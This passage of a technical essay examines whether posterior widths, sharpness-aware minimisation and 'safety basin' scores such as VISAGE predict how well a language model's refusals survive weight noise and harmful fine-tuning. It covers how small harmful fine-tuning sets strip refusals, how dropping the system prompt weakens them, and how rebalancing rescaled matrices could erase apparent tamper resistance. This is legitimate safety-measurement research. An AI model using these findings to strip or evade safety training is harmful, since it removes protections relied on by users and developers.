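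The refusal has become only 3.1 times harder to overturn, so the width exaggerates the improvement by a factor of three. At p = 0.99999, the width is 95 times its value at p = 0.9, while the margin is only 5.2 times its value there. This saturation problem arises because the loss is so flat near certainty that its local curvature is a poor guide to how far away the point of compliance is.

A full variational fit is less affected because it averages the curvature over the noise. Some of the noisy weights have a lower p and therefore a higher curvature. With λ = 1,000 and s = 1, the width grows about eightfold instead of 9.5-fold, which is still far more than the margin.

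The same problem occurs in research on sharpness. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) examines adaptive sharpness, which measures each weight's change relative to its size. Even for a linear classifier that already gets every training example right, scaling up the weights lowers both the loss and the sharpness towards zero. The classifier makes the same decisions with more confidence.

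The wording of refusals adds a second distortion. A model might be 99.9% certain to refuse but evenly split between starting with "I can't" and "I cannot". If a weight affects both choices equally strongly, each contributes to the measured curvature in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for the wording and about 0.001 for the choice to refuse. The wording therefore contributes about 250 times as much, and a safety width can be narrow mainly because the model has several ways of declining. Pooling all the openings that count as refusals and using the logarithm of their total probability would remove most of this effect, but not saturation. Reporting the average logit margin beside the width would at least show whether a wide posterior comes mostly from confidence.

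### How the same model can have different widths

Raw widths also depend on choices unrelated to the model. In standard variational inference, λ is the number of examples. If two laboratories test the same model, one with 100 prompts and the other with 10,000, the second laboratory's λ is 100 times larger and its widths are ten times narrower wherever the data determine them. Summing the loss over a 50-token refusal instead of averaging it also multiplies the curvature by 50, which narrows the widths about sevenfold.

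The prior limits every width to at most 1/√s₀, which is 0.1 when s₀ = 100. If λ is also 100, a weight with curvature 0.01 has a width of 0.0995 and one with curvature 0.0001 has a width of 0.1000, so a hundredfold difference in curvature changes the width by only about 0.5%. Saturation makes this more likely, because confident refusals have low curvature, which puts many widths close to the limit. In IVON, λ times the weight decay δ takes the place of s₀, so the limit is 1/√(λδ), and 100 times more data makes every width ten times smaller, including those that the prior determines.

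Even with λ and the prior fixed, the widths would still depend on the coordinates in which the model stores what it has learned. In a transformer's attention layers, a value matrix extracts information from each token, and an output matrix writes it into the token that receives it. Only the product of the two matrices affects the result, so multiplying every entry of the value matrix by a positive number a and every entry of the output matrix by 1/a leaves every reply unchanged. But this multiplies the gradients by 1/a for the value matrix and by a for the output matrix. The Fisher entries change by the squares of those factors, so if the prior is negligible, the value widths are multiplied by a and the output widths are divided by a.

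With a = 10, the value weights appear ten times more robust than before and the output weights ten times less robust. If the two matrices started with equal total curvature, their combined sum of 1/σ² rises about 50-fold. The mean of log σ does not change if the matrices are the same size. In many current models, however, several attention heads share one value matrix, so the value matrix is smaller than the output matrix and the mean falls.

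In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved that this effect has no upper limit in networks with ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. At any minimum where the Hessian is not zero, scaling one layer up and another down by the same factor can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and its trace arbitrarily large without changing the network's outputs. In deeper networks, the same method can make many eigenvalues large at once. They were arguing against flatness as an explanation of why networks perform well on new data, but the algebra applies equally to a safety loss.

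Most current chat models don't use plain ReLU layers. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) lists the pairs of matrices that can still be rescaled exactly. They include the query and key matrices, which determine how much each token attends to the others, and the value and output matrices. In SwiGLU layers, a common type of gated layer, the "up" and "down" matrices also form such a pair, but the gate matrix must stay as it is.

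The change in widths partly reflects a real difference between the models. After the rescaling, the output weights are ten times smaller, so noise of a fixed size damages them more. Rescaling can also affect later training. Kim rescaled the matrix pairs of a model with 123.8 million weights and resumed training. The validation loss was almost the same at the restart, but the final perplexity was 3.78 higher than in an unmodified run. Periodically rebalancing the pairs brought the final perplexity to within 0.02 of the unmodified run.

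Kim was studying ordinary language modelling, but the result suggests one way tamper resistance could be illusory. A rescaled model might resist fine-tuning under an attacker's usual settings, but an attacker who rebalanced the matrices first would remove that resistance with almost no effort. A measure of how well a model has learned to refuse should therefore give the same value for every rescaled copy, although a measure of tolerance to fixed-size noise should vary between copies.

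### LoRA factors

If a developer adds refusals with a LoRA adapter, only the product of the two narrow matrices B and A affects the model. Multiplying B by a constant and dividing A by the same constant changes the factors' widths but not the adapter. The product of two Gaussian factors is also not Gaussian, as Cong and colleagues pointed out in 2024, so the factors' widths are not the widths of the change the adapter makes.

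A one-number example suggests a better quantity. Let b = 1 and a = 1, each with a width of 0.1. The variance of their product is

b²σₐ² + a²σ_b² + σₐ²σ_b² = 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.0001 = 0.0201

which gives a width of 0.14. Now multiply b by ten and divide a by ten. With a negligible prior, the factors' widths become 1 and 0.01, but the three terms, and so the width of the product, stay exactly the same. The developer should therefore report the width of the product. This is harder when the adapter has a rank above one, because the columns of B can then be mixed with one another as well as rescaled.

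### Repairs and their limits

When λ and the prior are fixed for every model, adding prompts reduces the estimation error without narrowing the posterior. The chosen values still affect which weights reach the ceiling, so the ranking of two models could reverse when λ changes. Repeating the comparison with several values of λ would show whether this happens.

Dividing each width by the size of its weight deals with rescaling. If a weight and its width both grow tenfold, the relative width σᵢ/|mᵢ| stays the same. A fixed prior spoils this, because its ceiling doesn't move with the weight. Setting the prior precision to κ/mᵢ², where κ is a constant shared by all models, gives

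σᵢ²/mᵢ² = 1/(λFᵢᵢmᵢ² + κ)

and Fᵢᵢmᵢ² is unchanged by rescaling, so the relative width is too. Weights close to zero cause difficulties, since their relative widths depend on a constant that the developer chose. Using the average size of a whole matrix instead avoids this.

As another remedy, Kim proposes rescaling each pair until both matrices have the same Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). This gives every rescaled copy of a model the same weights without changing the model's outputs. A developer could do this once before measuring anything. The widths would then describe the balanced copy, which may not be the one people download.

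Dividing safety width by capability width cancels factors common to both. When the prior is negligible, rescaling a weight multiplies both of its widths by the same amount, and λ cancels if it is the same for both. Saturation doesn't cancel, so if a typical refusal token has a probability of 0.999 and a typical token in an ordinary answer has a probability of 0.5, the ratio is about 16 even when a weight affects both equally strongly. The ratio can also rise because a model's capabilities have become more fragile, which would not make its refusals any safer.

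None of these repairs handles every change of coordinates. Within an attention head, the value matrix can mix the internal dimensions in any invertible way without changing the model's behavior, as long as the output matrix undoes the mixing. Suppose two weights have safety curvatures of 100 and 1 and capability curvatures of 1 and 100. Their ratios of safety to capability width are 0.1 and 10, which marks the first weight as a weak point for refusals. Rotating the two dimensions by 45 degrees makes all four diagonal curvatures 50.5 and both ratios 1, so the weak point no longer shows up in the widths even though it is still in the model.

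*Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) estimates that these symmetries make half the weights in a simple attention layer redundant. LoRA factors have the same kind of symmetry. To account for the symmetries, the paper measures the size of a change relative to the whole matrix instead of one entry at a time, and looks for the worst change along curved paths that respect the symmetry. It compares how well the resulting "geodesic sharpness" and adaptive sharpness, which works weight by weight, predict the generalisation gap (the difference between a model's error on new data and on its training data).

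| Rank correlation with the generalisation gap | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic sharpness, two versions |
|---|---|---|
| 72 image classifiers fine-tuned on ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 and −0.70 |
| 35 BERT language models fine-tuned on MNLI | 0.06 | 0.28 and 0.38 |

Correcting for the symmetries strengthened the relationship in both cases, so the choice of coordinates probably hides useful information in real transformers. But the sign of the relationship differed, with the sharpest image classifiers generalising best and the sharpest language models having larger generalisation gaps. Even a measure with the right symmetries therefore needs testing against the outcome it is supposed to predict. The two versions of the measure also gave different correlations for the language models, and the symmetry alone does not determine which version to use.

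For a LoRA adapter, it takes less computation to rewrite the factors in a standard form using a singular value decomposition of their product. In most cases this fixes both the scale and the mixing, so equivalent adapters would get the same widths. However, the standard form is a convention, and a different one would give different widths.

### What researchers have tested

No published study appears to have fitted a mean-field posterior to a safety-tuned model and tested whether its widths predict how much the weights can change before refusals break down. The closest work is by Springer and colleagues, who computed safety Fisher matrices for Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B and used them to score the weight changes from particular fine-tuning runs (the Overlap Score). Computing this score requires both the original and the fine-tuned weights, whereas a safety width uses only the original model.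 Two models are also too few to test whether a width ranks models correctly.

Other researchers have tested parts of the idea on outcomes other than refusals. Cong and colleagues used posterior widths to help identify adapter weights that they could prune with little effect on the model's accuracy. Shen and colleagues used IVON's posterior to predict how well networks would generalise. Da Silva and colleagues compared many models, as a test of safety width would have to, but they measured sharpness and generalisation.

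A direct test could start with random noise, where the derivation is strongest. Researchers would compute safety widths for a few dozen models with the same prompts, λ and prior, and record the predicted rise in safety loss. They would then add the same noise to each model and measure both the loss and the attack success rate. The widths would have to predict the results better than the average logit margin, which can be computed without a posterior. Fine-tuning and deliberate attacks would need separate tests, because the formula for random noise does not cover deliberately chosen changes.

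## What SAM penalises and how it relates to posterior variance

Posterior width predicts the average damage from random noise. An attacker chooses the direction of the weight change, so the worst damage from a change of a given size matters too. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that lowers an estimate of this worst damage. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) introduced it to help image classifiers do better on new data, not to resist tampering.

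### The worst point in a ball

SAM replaces the loss at the current weights w with the highest loss within a distance ρ of them:

minimise over w: max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) + c‖w‖²

Here ε is a change to the weights, ‖ε‖ is its length, and the last term is ordinary weight decay. The sharpness is the maximum minus L(w).

Finding the exact maximum at every training step would cost far too much, so Foret and colleagues make two approximations. They treat the loss inside the ball as a straight slope, which means that the worst change points along the gradient. They also ignore the fact that this worst change shifts as the weights move, which removes the second derivatives from the calculation. A training step then needs only two gradients:

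1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at w on a batch of examples.
2. Move to the trial point w + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient there on the same batch.
4. Go back to w and take an ordinary training step with the second gradient.

SAM roughly doubles the computation needed for training, but it reduced the error of a large ImageNet classifier from 20.3% to 18.4%. In a smaller network, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the end of training was about 1.0 with SAM and 24 without it. Restoring the second derivatives that SAM omits increased the test error in the only experiment on this, and Foret and colleagues could not explain why.

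The straight-slope approximation can fail near a minimum. In the two-weight valley with curvatures 100 and 1, the gradient at the point (0.0001, 0.1) is (0.01, 0.1), which points mostly along the valley floor. A step of length 0.05 in that direction raises the loss by 0.0075. A step of the same length straight up the wall raises it by 0.126, about 17 times as much.

### Scaling the ball to the weights

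A ball of fixed radius has the same rescaling problem as a raw posterior width. Adaptive SAM, which Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021) proposed in *ASAM*, measures each change relative to the size of the weight:

√(Σᵢ (εᵢ/|wᵢ|)²) ≤ ρ

With ρ = 0.5, a weight of 2 can move by up to 1, and a weight of 0.02 by up to 0.01. The straight-slope approximation now gives the worst change as

εᵢ = ρ·wᵢ²gᵢ / √(Σⱼ wⱼ²gⱼ²)

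Kwon and colleagues proved that rescaled copies of a network have the same adaptive sharpness. In practice they add a small constant to each |wᵢ| for stability, so the sharpness is only approximately the same. The radii of ASAM and SAM are not comparable. For the same image datasets, they used radii of 0.5 and 1.0 for ASAM and 0.05 and 0.1 for SAM.

They also compared networks trained with different batch sizes, learning rates, weight decay and dropout. The rank correlation with the generalisation gap was 0.64 for adaptive sharpness and 0.17 for ordinary sharpness. The difference was largest when only weight decay varied (0.53 against −0.30), which makes sense because weight decay changes the size of the weights. However, adaptive sharpness was much less reliable in da Silva and colleagues' transformers, so the result may not carry over to language models.

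### Average damage and worst damage

As in the two-weight valley, Gaussian noise at a minimum raises the average loss in proportion to the trace of the Hessian H. The weight change of length ρ that raises the loss most lies along the direction of greatest curvature, so for a given ρ the increase depends only on H's largest eigenvalue, λ_max.

| | Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per weight | Worst change of length ρ |
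|---|---|---|
| Rise in loss at a minimum | ½σ²·Tr(H) | ½ρ²·λ_max |
| Contribution of a gradient g away from a minimum | zero on average | about ρ‖g‖ when ρ is small |
| Can the total be negative? | yes, if the loss curves downwards enough | no, because ε = 0 is allowed |

Ujváry and colleagues derive the trace penalty for Gaussian noise and show that, to first order in ρ, SAM penalises the length of the gradient. For small changes the gradient term is larger than the curvature term, because it shrinks with ρ and the curvature term with ρ². With a gradient of length 1, a largest eigenvalue of 10 and ρ = 0.05, the gradient term is 0.05 and the curvature term is at most 0.0125. SAM's sharpness has an advantage here over posterior width, which does not include the gradient.

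### Matching a radius to a noise level

To compare the two penalties fairly, the changes should have the same length. If a model has P weights and each receives noise with standard deviation σ, the average squared length of the noise is Pσ². When P is large, nearly every draw has a length close to σ√P, so the matching radius is

ρ = σ√P

With this conversion, the worst change does P·λ_max/Tr(H) times as much damage as the noise does on average. This ratio is the curvature in the worst direction divided by the average curvature.

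Because the noise is concentrated near the surface of the ball, the highest loss in the ball is a loose upper bound on the average loss under the noise. Foret and colleagues used this in the last step of their theoretical justification for SAM. They bounded the error on new data using the average loss under Gaussian noise, then replaced the average with the maximum. Ujváry and colleagues point out that the bound is stronger without that last step. In theory, penalising the average should therefore work at least as well as penalising the maximum. But when Foret and colleagues trained a network with random changes of fixed length instead of SAM's changes, its test accuracy was lower than with SAM.

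SAM's usual radius may explain this. Foret and colleagues recommend ρ = 0.05 as a default. In ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 270,000 weights, random noise of that length is about 0.0001 per weight. In a language model with three billion weights, it is about 0.0000009 per weight. Noise of 0.001 per weight in the same language model has a length of about 55, more than a thousand times SAM's radius. A random change of length 0.05 raises the loss by only 0.00125 times the average curvature, which is probably negligible. SAM can still have an effect at this radius because it puts the whole change into one direction chosen to raise the loss.

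Weight changes of the same length can do different amounts of damage. Random noise does as much damage as SAM's worst-case change of length ρ when its standard deviation is σ = ρ√(λ_max/Tr(H)), which depends on the model. In the earlier example of a million weights, with curvature 100 in one direction and 1 in the others, noise of length 50 does about as much damage as a worst-case change of length 5. A developer who knows how much noise a model tolerates therefore still needs λ_max to calculate a safe radius.

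### From the expected loss to the maximum loss

Möllenhoff and Khan (2022), in *SAM as an Optimal Relaxation of Bayes*, found a closer connection between the average and the maximum. They start with a Gaussian posterior that has the same variance σ² for every weight. The part of the variational objective that depends on its mean m is

E[ℓ(m + ε)] + (δ/2)‖m‖²

where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and the second term comes from the prior. SAM's objective has the same form, with a maximum in place of the average.

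To get from one to the other, they flip the sign of the expected loss and treat it as a function of the Gaussian's mean and mean square. This function may have many dips, so they replace it with the highest convex function that never rises above it. (In one dimension, this is like pulling a string tight underneath a bumpy curve.) Computing the convex function involves finding the Gaussian that gives the highest average of the loss plus a quadratic term. No average can exceed the highest single value, but a Gaussian can come as close as we like by shrinking to a spike at the worst point. The average therefore turns into a maximum:

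max over ε of [ℓ(m + ε) − ‖ε‖²/(2σ²)]

This is a softer version of SAM's maximum that penalises large weight changes instead of forbidding them. Möllenhoff and Khan's main theorem is that for every ρ and every strength of weight decay, there is a σ and a prior for which the softer objective has the same minimiser as SAM. In this sense ρ corresponds to σ. Increasing either one smooths the objective and gradually removes its sharp minima.

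The theorem assumes that the loss is continuous, bounded below and no higher than some quadratic function. It also assumes that SAM's worst change lies on the edge of the ball. This second assumption could fail if the loss has a local maximum inside the ball, which Möllenhoff and Khan consider unlikely near trained weights.

Their proof matches the conditions for a stationary point in the two problems:

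softer objective: ε = σ²·∇ℓ(m + ε)

SAM: ε = (ρ/μ)·∇ℓ(w + ε)

The conditions agree when σ² = ρ/μ. Since SAM's change has length ρ, μ must be the length of the gradient at the worst point. If that length is 2 and ρ = 0.05, then σ is about 0.16. In a model with a million weights, the equal-length conversion, which makes the noise as long as SAM's change, would give σ = 0.00005. The theorem's σ is different because it controls how strongly the softer objective penalises long changes. Noise with that standard deviation would not match SAM's change in length or harm.

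It also does not measure the model's posterior width. The researcher chooses ρ, SAM trains only the mean, and the theorem guarantees that a matching σ exists. The match depends on the gradient at the worst point, but a single σ for all the weights cannot show which of them are fragile.

### Learning the variances with bSAM

Möllenhoff and Khan also derived a variant, Bayesian SAM (bSAM), that learns a separate variance for each weight. It stores a mean ω and a scale s for every weight and trains on N examples as follows.

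1. Draw a set of weights from the current posterior and compute the batch gradient g there.
2. Move from the mean to the trial point ω + ρg/s, dividing weight by weight.
3. Compute the gradient at the trial point and use its running average, divided by s, to update the mean.
4. Update the scale: s ← β₂s + (1 − β₂)(√s·|g| + δ + γ), where δ is the weight decay and γ is a constant, set to 0.1.
5. Set the width of each weight to 1/√(Ns).

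They tested bSAM on image classifiers, averaging predictions over 32 draws from the posterior. For a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, accuracy was 88.7% with bSAM, 87.5% with SAM and 86.6% with ordinary gradient descent. The calibration errors, in the same order, were 0.016, 0.071 and 0.084. With augmentation, SAM and bSAM were about equally accurate (92.3% and 92.2%), but bSAM was still better calibrated. It was also less sensitive to the choice of ρ.

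These results support bSAM as a training method, but its widths do not measure curvature directly. If δ and γ are negligible, step 4 settles where √s equals the average size of the batch gradient, so the width is 1/(√N × that average). Near a minimum, most of the batch gradient comes from the random choice of examples. A batch four times larger would halve this noise and double the widths, even with the same model. The constant γ limits every width to about 0.014 when there are 50,000 training examples. IVON's estimate, which uses the change in gradient across the posterior, is closer to the curvature needed to measure how easily safety fine-tuning breaks.

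Widths estimated after training with ordinary SAM can be too large. In a logistic regression with two weights, Möllenhoff and Khan found that a Laplace approximation around SAM's solution made the posterior too wide, because the approximation used only the local curvature. The posterior from bSAM was close to the exact one. A developer who measured the safety width of a SAM-trained model from its local curvature could make the same error.

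### Which sharpness SAM lowers in practice

SAM's two approximations affect which kind of flatness it produces. In *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, Wen, Ma and Li (2022) worked out which minima different objectives favour when the training loss has many equally good ones and ρ is small.

| Where the objective evaluates the loss | Minima it favours |
|---|---|
| At the worst point in the ball | Those with the smallest λ_max |
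| One step of length ρ along the gradient | Those with the smallest non-zero eigenvalue |
| At random points at distance ρ, averaged | Those with the smallest trace |

The straight-slope approximation alone would make SAM minimise the objective in the second row, which could leave the steepest direction as steep as before. SAM also drops the second derivatives, so it doesn't minimise that objective. Wen and colleagues proved that the two errors cancel when each step uses the whole training set, and that full-batch SAM lowers λ_max. Late in training, the gradient gradually aligns with the steepest direction, so the trial step follows that direction instead of the valley floor.

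When each step uses a single example, SAM lowers the trace instead. Wen and colleagues illustrate this with a model of four weights and two training examples. Each example curves the loss in only one direction, so reducing the largest eigenvalue for each example reduces their sum, which is the trace.

Both results assume a small radius, a small learning rate and minima that form a smooth surface. Language models usually train with batch sizes between these two extremes, where the gradient may not line up with the direction of greatest curvature. *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) proposes Eigen-SAM, which periodically estimates that direction and adjusts SAM's trial step by adding the direction's component perpendicular to the gradient.

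Dividing a batch into parts and finding a separate worst change for each can also improve SAM. In Möllenhoff and Khan's tests on CIFAR-100, dividing batches of 128 into sixteen parts raised SAM's accuracy from 55.9% to 59.5%. Their theory does not explain the gain. If smaller parts move SAM towards single-example behaviour, the gain would fit Wen and colleagues' suggestion that the trace matters most for practical performance.

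### How noise during training lowers sharpness

Training with random noise can also lower λ_max, even though the noise penalty depends on the trace. For a single weight w with loss ½hw², each step of gradient descent with learning rate α multiplies w by 1 − αh, so training diverges if the curvature h is above 2/α. In neural networks trained with a constant learning rate, λ_max tends to rise to about 2/α and then stay near it, which researchers call the edge of stability.

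Ghosh and colleagues calculated how this limit changes when each step uses the average gradient over K random draws from a Gaussian posterior with fixed variance σ². For one weight with current mean m, their condition for the loss to fall on average reduces to

h < (2/α) · m²/(m² + σ²/K)

If m and σ are both 0.1, the limit is half its usual value with one draw and 80% of its usual value with four. Higher variance or fewer draws lower the limit, which makes sharp regions unstable, so training moves to flatter ones.

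They tested this on three kinds of image classifier, including a vision transformer. In all three, variational training reached lower sharpness and higher test accuracy than gradient descent. In the simplest network, at each of three learning rates, sharpness fell as the variance rose or the number of draws fell, although some of the noisier settings made training diverge. IVON also settled at lower sharpness than Adam when they adjusted the curvature for each optimiser's step sizes. They did not derive an exact limit for IVON, whose variances change during training.

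SAM similarly holds down large eigenvalues throughout training, not only near a minimum, as Agarwala and Dauphin (2023) showed in *SAM operates far from home*. In a simplified setting, their theory predicts λ_max from the learning rate and ρ.

In Ghosh and colleagues' main experiments, the researcher sets the variance, which makes the model flatter. For a safety width, the model is already fixed and its curvature determines the variance. The edge of stability also complicates comparisons between finished models, because if one developer used half the learning rate of another, the first model could end up about twice as sharp for that reason alone.

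### Flatness as a training target and as a measurement

A training method can work well with a poor estimate of sharpness. Foret and colleagues trained classifiers using between one and five gradient steps to search for the worst point. On CIFAR-10, test error was 2.77% with both one step and five. But the sharpness they estimated at the end of training, measured as a rise in the error rate, was 0.17 with one step and 2.26 with five. Some of this difference may come from the models themselves, since each number of steps produced a different model. Even so, one gradient step is a doubtful way to measure the sharpness of a finished model.

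Power iteration is a better way to estimate λ_max. It starts with a random direction, multiplies it by the Hessian or Fisher matrix, rescales the result to length one and repeats. The component along the steepest direction grows fastest, so the result soon points almost entirely that way. In the two-weight valley, a starting direction of (1, 1) becomes (100, 1) after one multiplication, before rescaling. Software can do these multiplications without writing out the matrix. For larger changes, curvature at the starting point is no longer a good guide, so the developer would need to search the ball with many gradient steps.

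SAM flattens whatever loss the developer trains on, so if few of the training examples are refusals, the safety loss could remain sharp.

Even if applying SAM during safety training makes refusals harder to remove, sharpness might still be a poor predictor of tamper resistance across unrelated models. Sharpness could also rank models correctly only because some other feature of their training, such as the learning rate, affects both sharpness and tamper resistance. In that case, lowering sharpness directly would not protect the refusals.

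## How refusals survive random weight noise

Posterior width has its clearest derivation for random weight noise, and researchers have directly measured how such noise affects refusals. In 2024, Peng and colleagues added noise to four chat models with seven or eight billion weights each: Vicuna-7B-v1.5, LLaMA2-7B-chat, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 and LLaMA3-8B-instruct. Each model kept refusing until the noise reached a certain size, beyond which its refusals collapsed almost immediately.

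### The safety basin

To test a model, they drew a random direction from a Gaussian and rescaled the part belonging to each layer until it was as long as that layer's own weights. They then moved the model along this direction and recorded

f(α) = S(θ + α·d)

where θ is the original weights, d the rescaled direction and S the ASR. At α = 0.1, the noise in every layer is a tenth as long as the weights to which it is added. They took 20 steps along each direction, gave each altered model the first 80 harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset, and counted refusals by keyword.

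The ASR hardly changed near the original weights but rose abruptly further out. Peng and colleagues named the flat region the safety basin. The four models' basins differed in depth and width, and LLaMA2-13B-chat had a wider basin than the 7B version. The basin had a similar shape when LlamaGuard 2, a model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe, replaced the keywords, and when the prompts came from a different dataset.

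*AsFT* (2025) formally defines the basin as the set of weight changes along two random directions, up to a chosen maximum length, for which the ASR stays at or below a chosen threshold. If the ASR rises steeply at the basin's edge, the choice of threshold has little effect on the basin's width.

The scoring method matters more, because a keyword scorer counts gibberish as a successful attack. At α = 0.5 and α = −0.5, LLaMA2-7B-chat produced strings of unrelated words when given a simple arithmetic problem and when asked for a tutorial on computer viruses. It stopped refusing at these points because the whole model had broken down. At α = −0.25, it solved the arithmetic problem and began to write guidelines for creating a virus. At α = 0.25, it refused to help with the virus but failed to solve the arithmetic problem. Its perplexity on ordinary prompts stayed low until |α| passed about 0.4,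 even where the ASR was already high, so noise can remove refusals from a model that is still fluent.

In these replies, the same noise also has different effects when its sign is reversed, as Kaya found with rounding errors. Curvature alone would predict equal damage for both signs, but one prompt and one direction are weak evidence.

Noise can also make a model refuse more. Peng and colleagues tried six published jailbreak prompts that had worked on LLaMA2-7B-chat. Four still worked, and some slightly altered copies of the model resisted far better than the original. A Vicuna model without its system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation) was also less safe at its original weights than at some nearby ones. For prompts like these, the safety loss may slope or curve downwards in some directions. A posterior width would then be misleading, because it treats every weight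 change as potentially harmful to safety.

### What VISAGE measures

Peng and colleagues condensed each model's basin into one number, which they called VISAGE:

VISAGE = E[S_max − S(α)], with α uniform between −a and a, and only where S(α) < S_max

They set a to 0.5 and S_max, the highest possible ASR, to 100. For LLaMA2-7B-chat they tried eight random directions and found that three gave nearly the same average as all eight, so they used three for the other scores.

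Taken literally, the condition at the end of the formula drops every point at which the ASR is 100%, so VISAGE mostly measures how safe a model is inside its basin and can miss how far the basin extends. Suppose one model never complies for |α| below 0.1, another never complies for |α| below 0.4, and both always comply beyond those points. Both models score 100, but without the condition they would score 20 and 80. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and suggest width as a separate measure for future work. Posterior width is meant to measure distance, so even perfect results for VISAGE would be only indirect evidence for it.

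The score also depends on the system prompt.

| Model | VISAGE with a system prompt | VISAGE with none |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B-instruct | 90.40 | 81.10 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 85.32 | 80.68 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 | 82.04 | 64.90 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 77.37 | 73.56 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 | 74.11 | 20.78 |

Each model used its own default system prompt except LLaMA3, which had none and used LLaMA2's. Without the system prompt, the older Mistral model lost 53 points and the newer one moved from third place to fourth. Anyone who downloads a model can leave out its system prompt, so a safety width computed with the prompt could measure protection that an attacker would remove. The developer should at least compute the widths with and without the prompt.

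### VISAGE as a predictor

VISAGE comes closest to a tested predictor of how well refusals survive later training. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of LLaMA2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B-v1.5 for five epochs on small sets of harmful examples, then measured the attack success rate (ASR) on all 520 AdvBench requests.

| | LLaMA2-7B-chat | Vicuna-7B-v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| VISAGE before fine-tuning | 85.32 | 73.26 |
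| ASR before fine-tuning | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| ASR after 10 harmful examples | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| ASR after 50 | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| ASR after 100 | 95.4% | 96.7% |

LLaMA2 had the higher VISAGE score and stayed slightly safer throughout, which Peng and colleagues take as evidence that VISAGE measures the risk of fine-tuning. But a random ranking of two models is right half the time, and the ASR before fine-tuning would have ranked them the same way. Fine-tuning on ten examples broke both models, and the difference between 85% and 89% would hardly affect a decision to release either one.

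The scores are also uncertain. Peng and colleagues list Vicuna's VISAGE as 73.26 beside the fine-tuning results and as 77.37 in their comparison of system prompts, although both figures should describe the same model with its default prompt. LLaMA2 ranks higher either way, but the two Vicuna scores differ by 4.11 points, a third of the gap between LLaMA2's score and the lower Vicuna score.

The choice of fine-tuning data matters far more. When Peng and colleagues mixed 100 safe examples with the 100 harmful ones and trained for ten epochs, the models kept refusing. VISAGE is computed before fine-tuning, so its value is the same whether fine-tuning will remove nearly all of LLaMA2's refusals or preserve them, and posterior width has the same limitation.

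Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used VISAGE mainly to track how far a model's safety drifts during benign fine-tuning in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,000 harmless examples from the instruction dataset Dolly, selecting those with the largest gradients, those with moderate gradients, or a random set. They averaged VISAGE over 100 directions.

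| | Qwen2.5-7B: VISAGE | ASR | Llama-3.1-8B: VISAGE | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 78.5 | 2.1% | 67.7 | 3.2% |
| Middling gradients | 65.5 | 5.8% | 59.3 | 4.9% |
| Random selection | 57.0 | 12.7% | 52.8 | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 48.8 | 18.4% | 48.9 | 15.1% |

Within each model, the ASR rises whenever VISAGE falls. Part of this agreement, but not all of it, is automatic, because VISAGE is computed by averaging attack success rates around the current weights. With the largest gradients, Qwen's VISAGE fell by almost 30 points while its ASR rose by about 16, so the surrounding region deteriorated more than the model at its centre.

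In the same figures, the starting VISAGE scores did not predict which model would end with the higher ASR. Qwen started almost 11 points above Llama but ended with the higher ASR in all three conditions. However, Bach and colleagues adjusted the range of noise for each model, so the two starting scores may not be comparable. If so, VISAGE can still show that a model is becoming more fragile, but it can't rank different models until everyone uses the same range. The same is true of safety widths computed with different values of λ.

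### Basins for other skills

Peng and colleagues thought the basin shape was specific to safety. When they tested LLaMA2-7B-chat on three subjects from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, its scores changed gradually with noise, without a sharp edge. In abstract algebra the model did well at α = 0.2, and in US foreign policy it did slightly better at α = 0.15 than with its original weights.

Chen and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2025. They added noise with the same standard deviation to every weight of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-8B, without scaling it to each layer, and scored the models' generated replies on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. Every skill had a basin, and the safety basin was about as wide as the one for general knowledge in Llama and Qwen but much narrower in Mistral. Noise that removes refusals from Llama or Qwen will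 therefore tend to damage their other abilities too, whereas Mistral can lose its refusals first. Comparing safety width with capability width is supposed to reveal this difference.

They attribute the disagreement to scoring, saying that Peng and colleagues scored MMLU by likelihood, which compares the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers. When they scored Qwen2.5-7B this way, its landscape became smooth too. Because the model stayed the same, this is good evidence that the scoring method can create or remove a basin. But generated answers do not always produce a clean edge. Qwen's coding score was 0.88 without noise, 0.80 with noise of 0.003 per weight, 0.74 at 0.004, 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. The score fell faster as noise increased, with no obvious boundary, so skills may still differ in how suddenly they fail.

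Badkur and Dak found an even larger effect of the scoring method in a preprint on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With heavy noise in the attention weights of a single layer, the model kept 47.4% of its MMLU score when they compared likelihoods, but only 4.4% when it had to generate an answer. In 93.1% of cases, they could not extract an answer from the generated text. Guessing probably explains much of the 47.4%. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that scored 65% before the noise would keep 38% of its score by choosing at random. Even so, they are right that a likelihood score can't show that a model with altered weights is usable.

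The safety loss is also a likelihood score, so it can indicate that a refusal is still more probable than a harmful answer even when the model can no longer write either one. A study of tamper resistance should count refusals, coherent harmful answers and gibberish as separate outcomes.

### How many directions are safe

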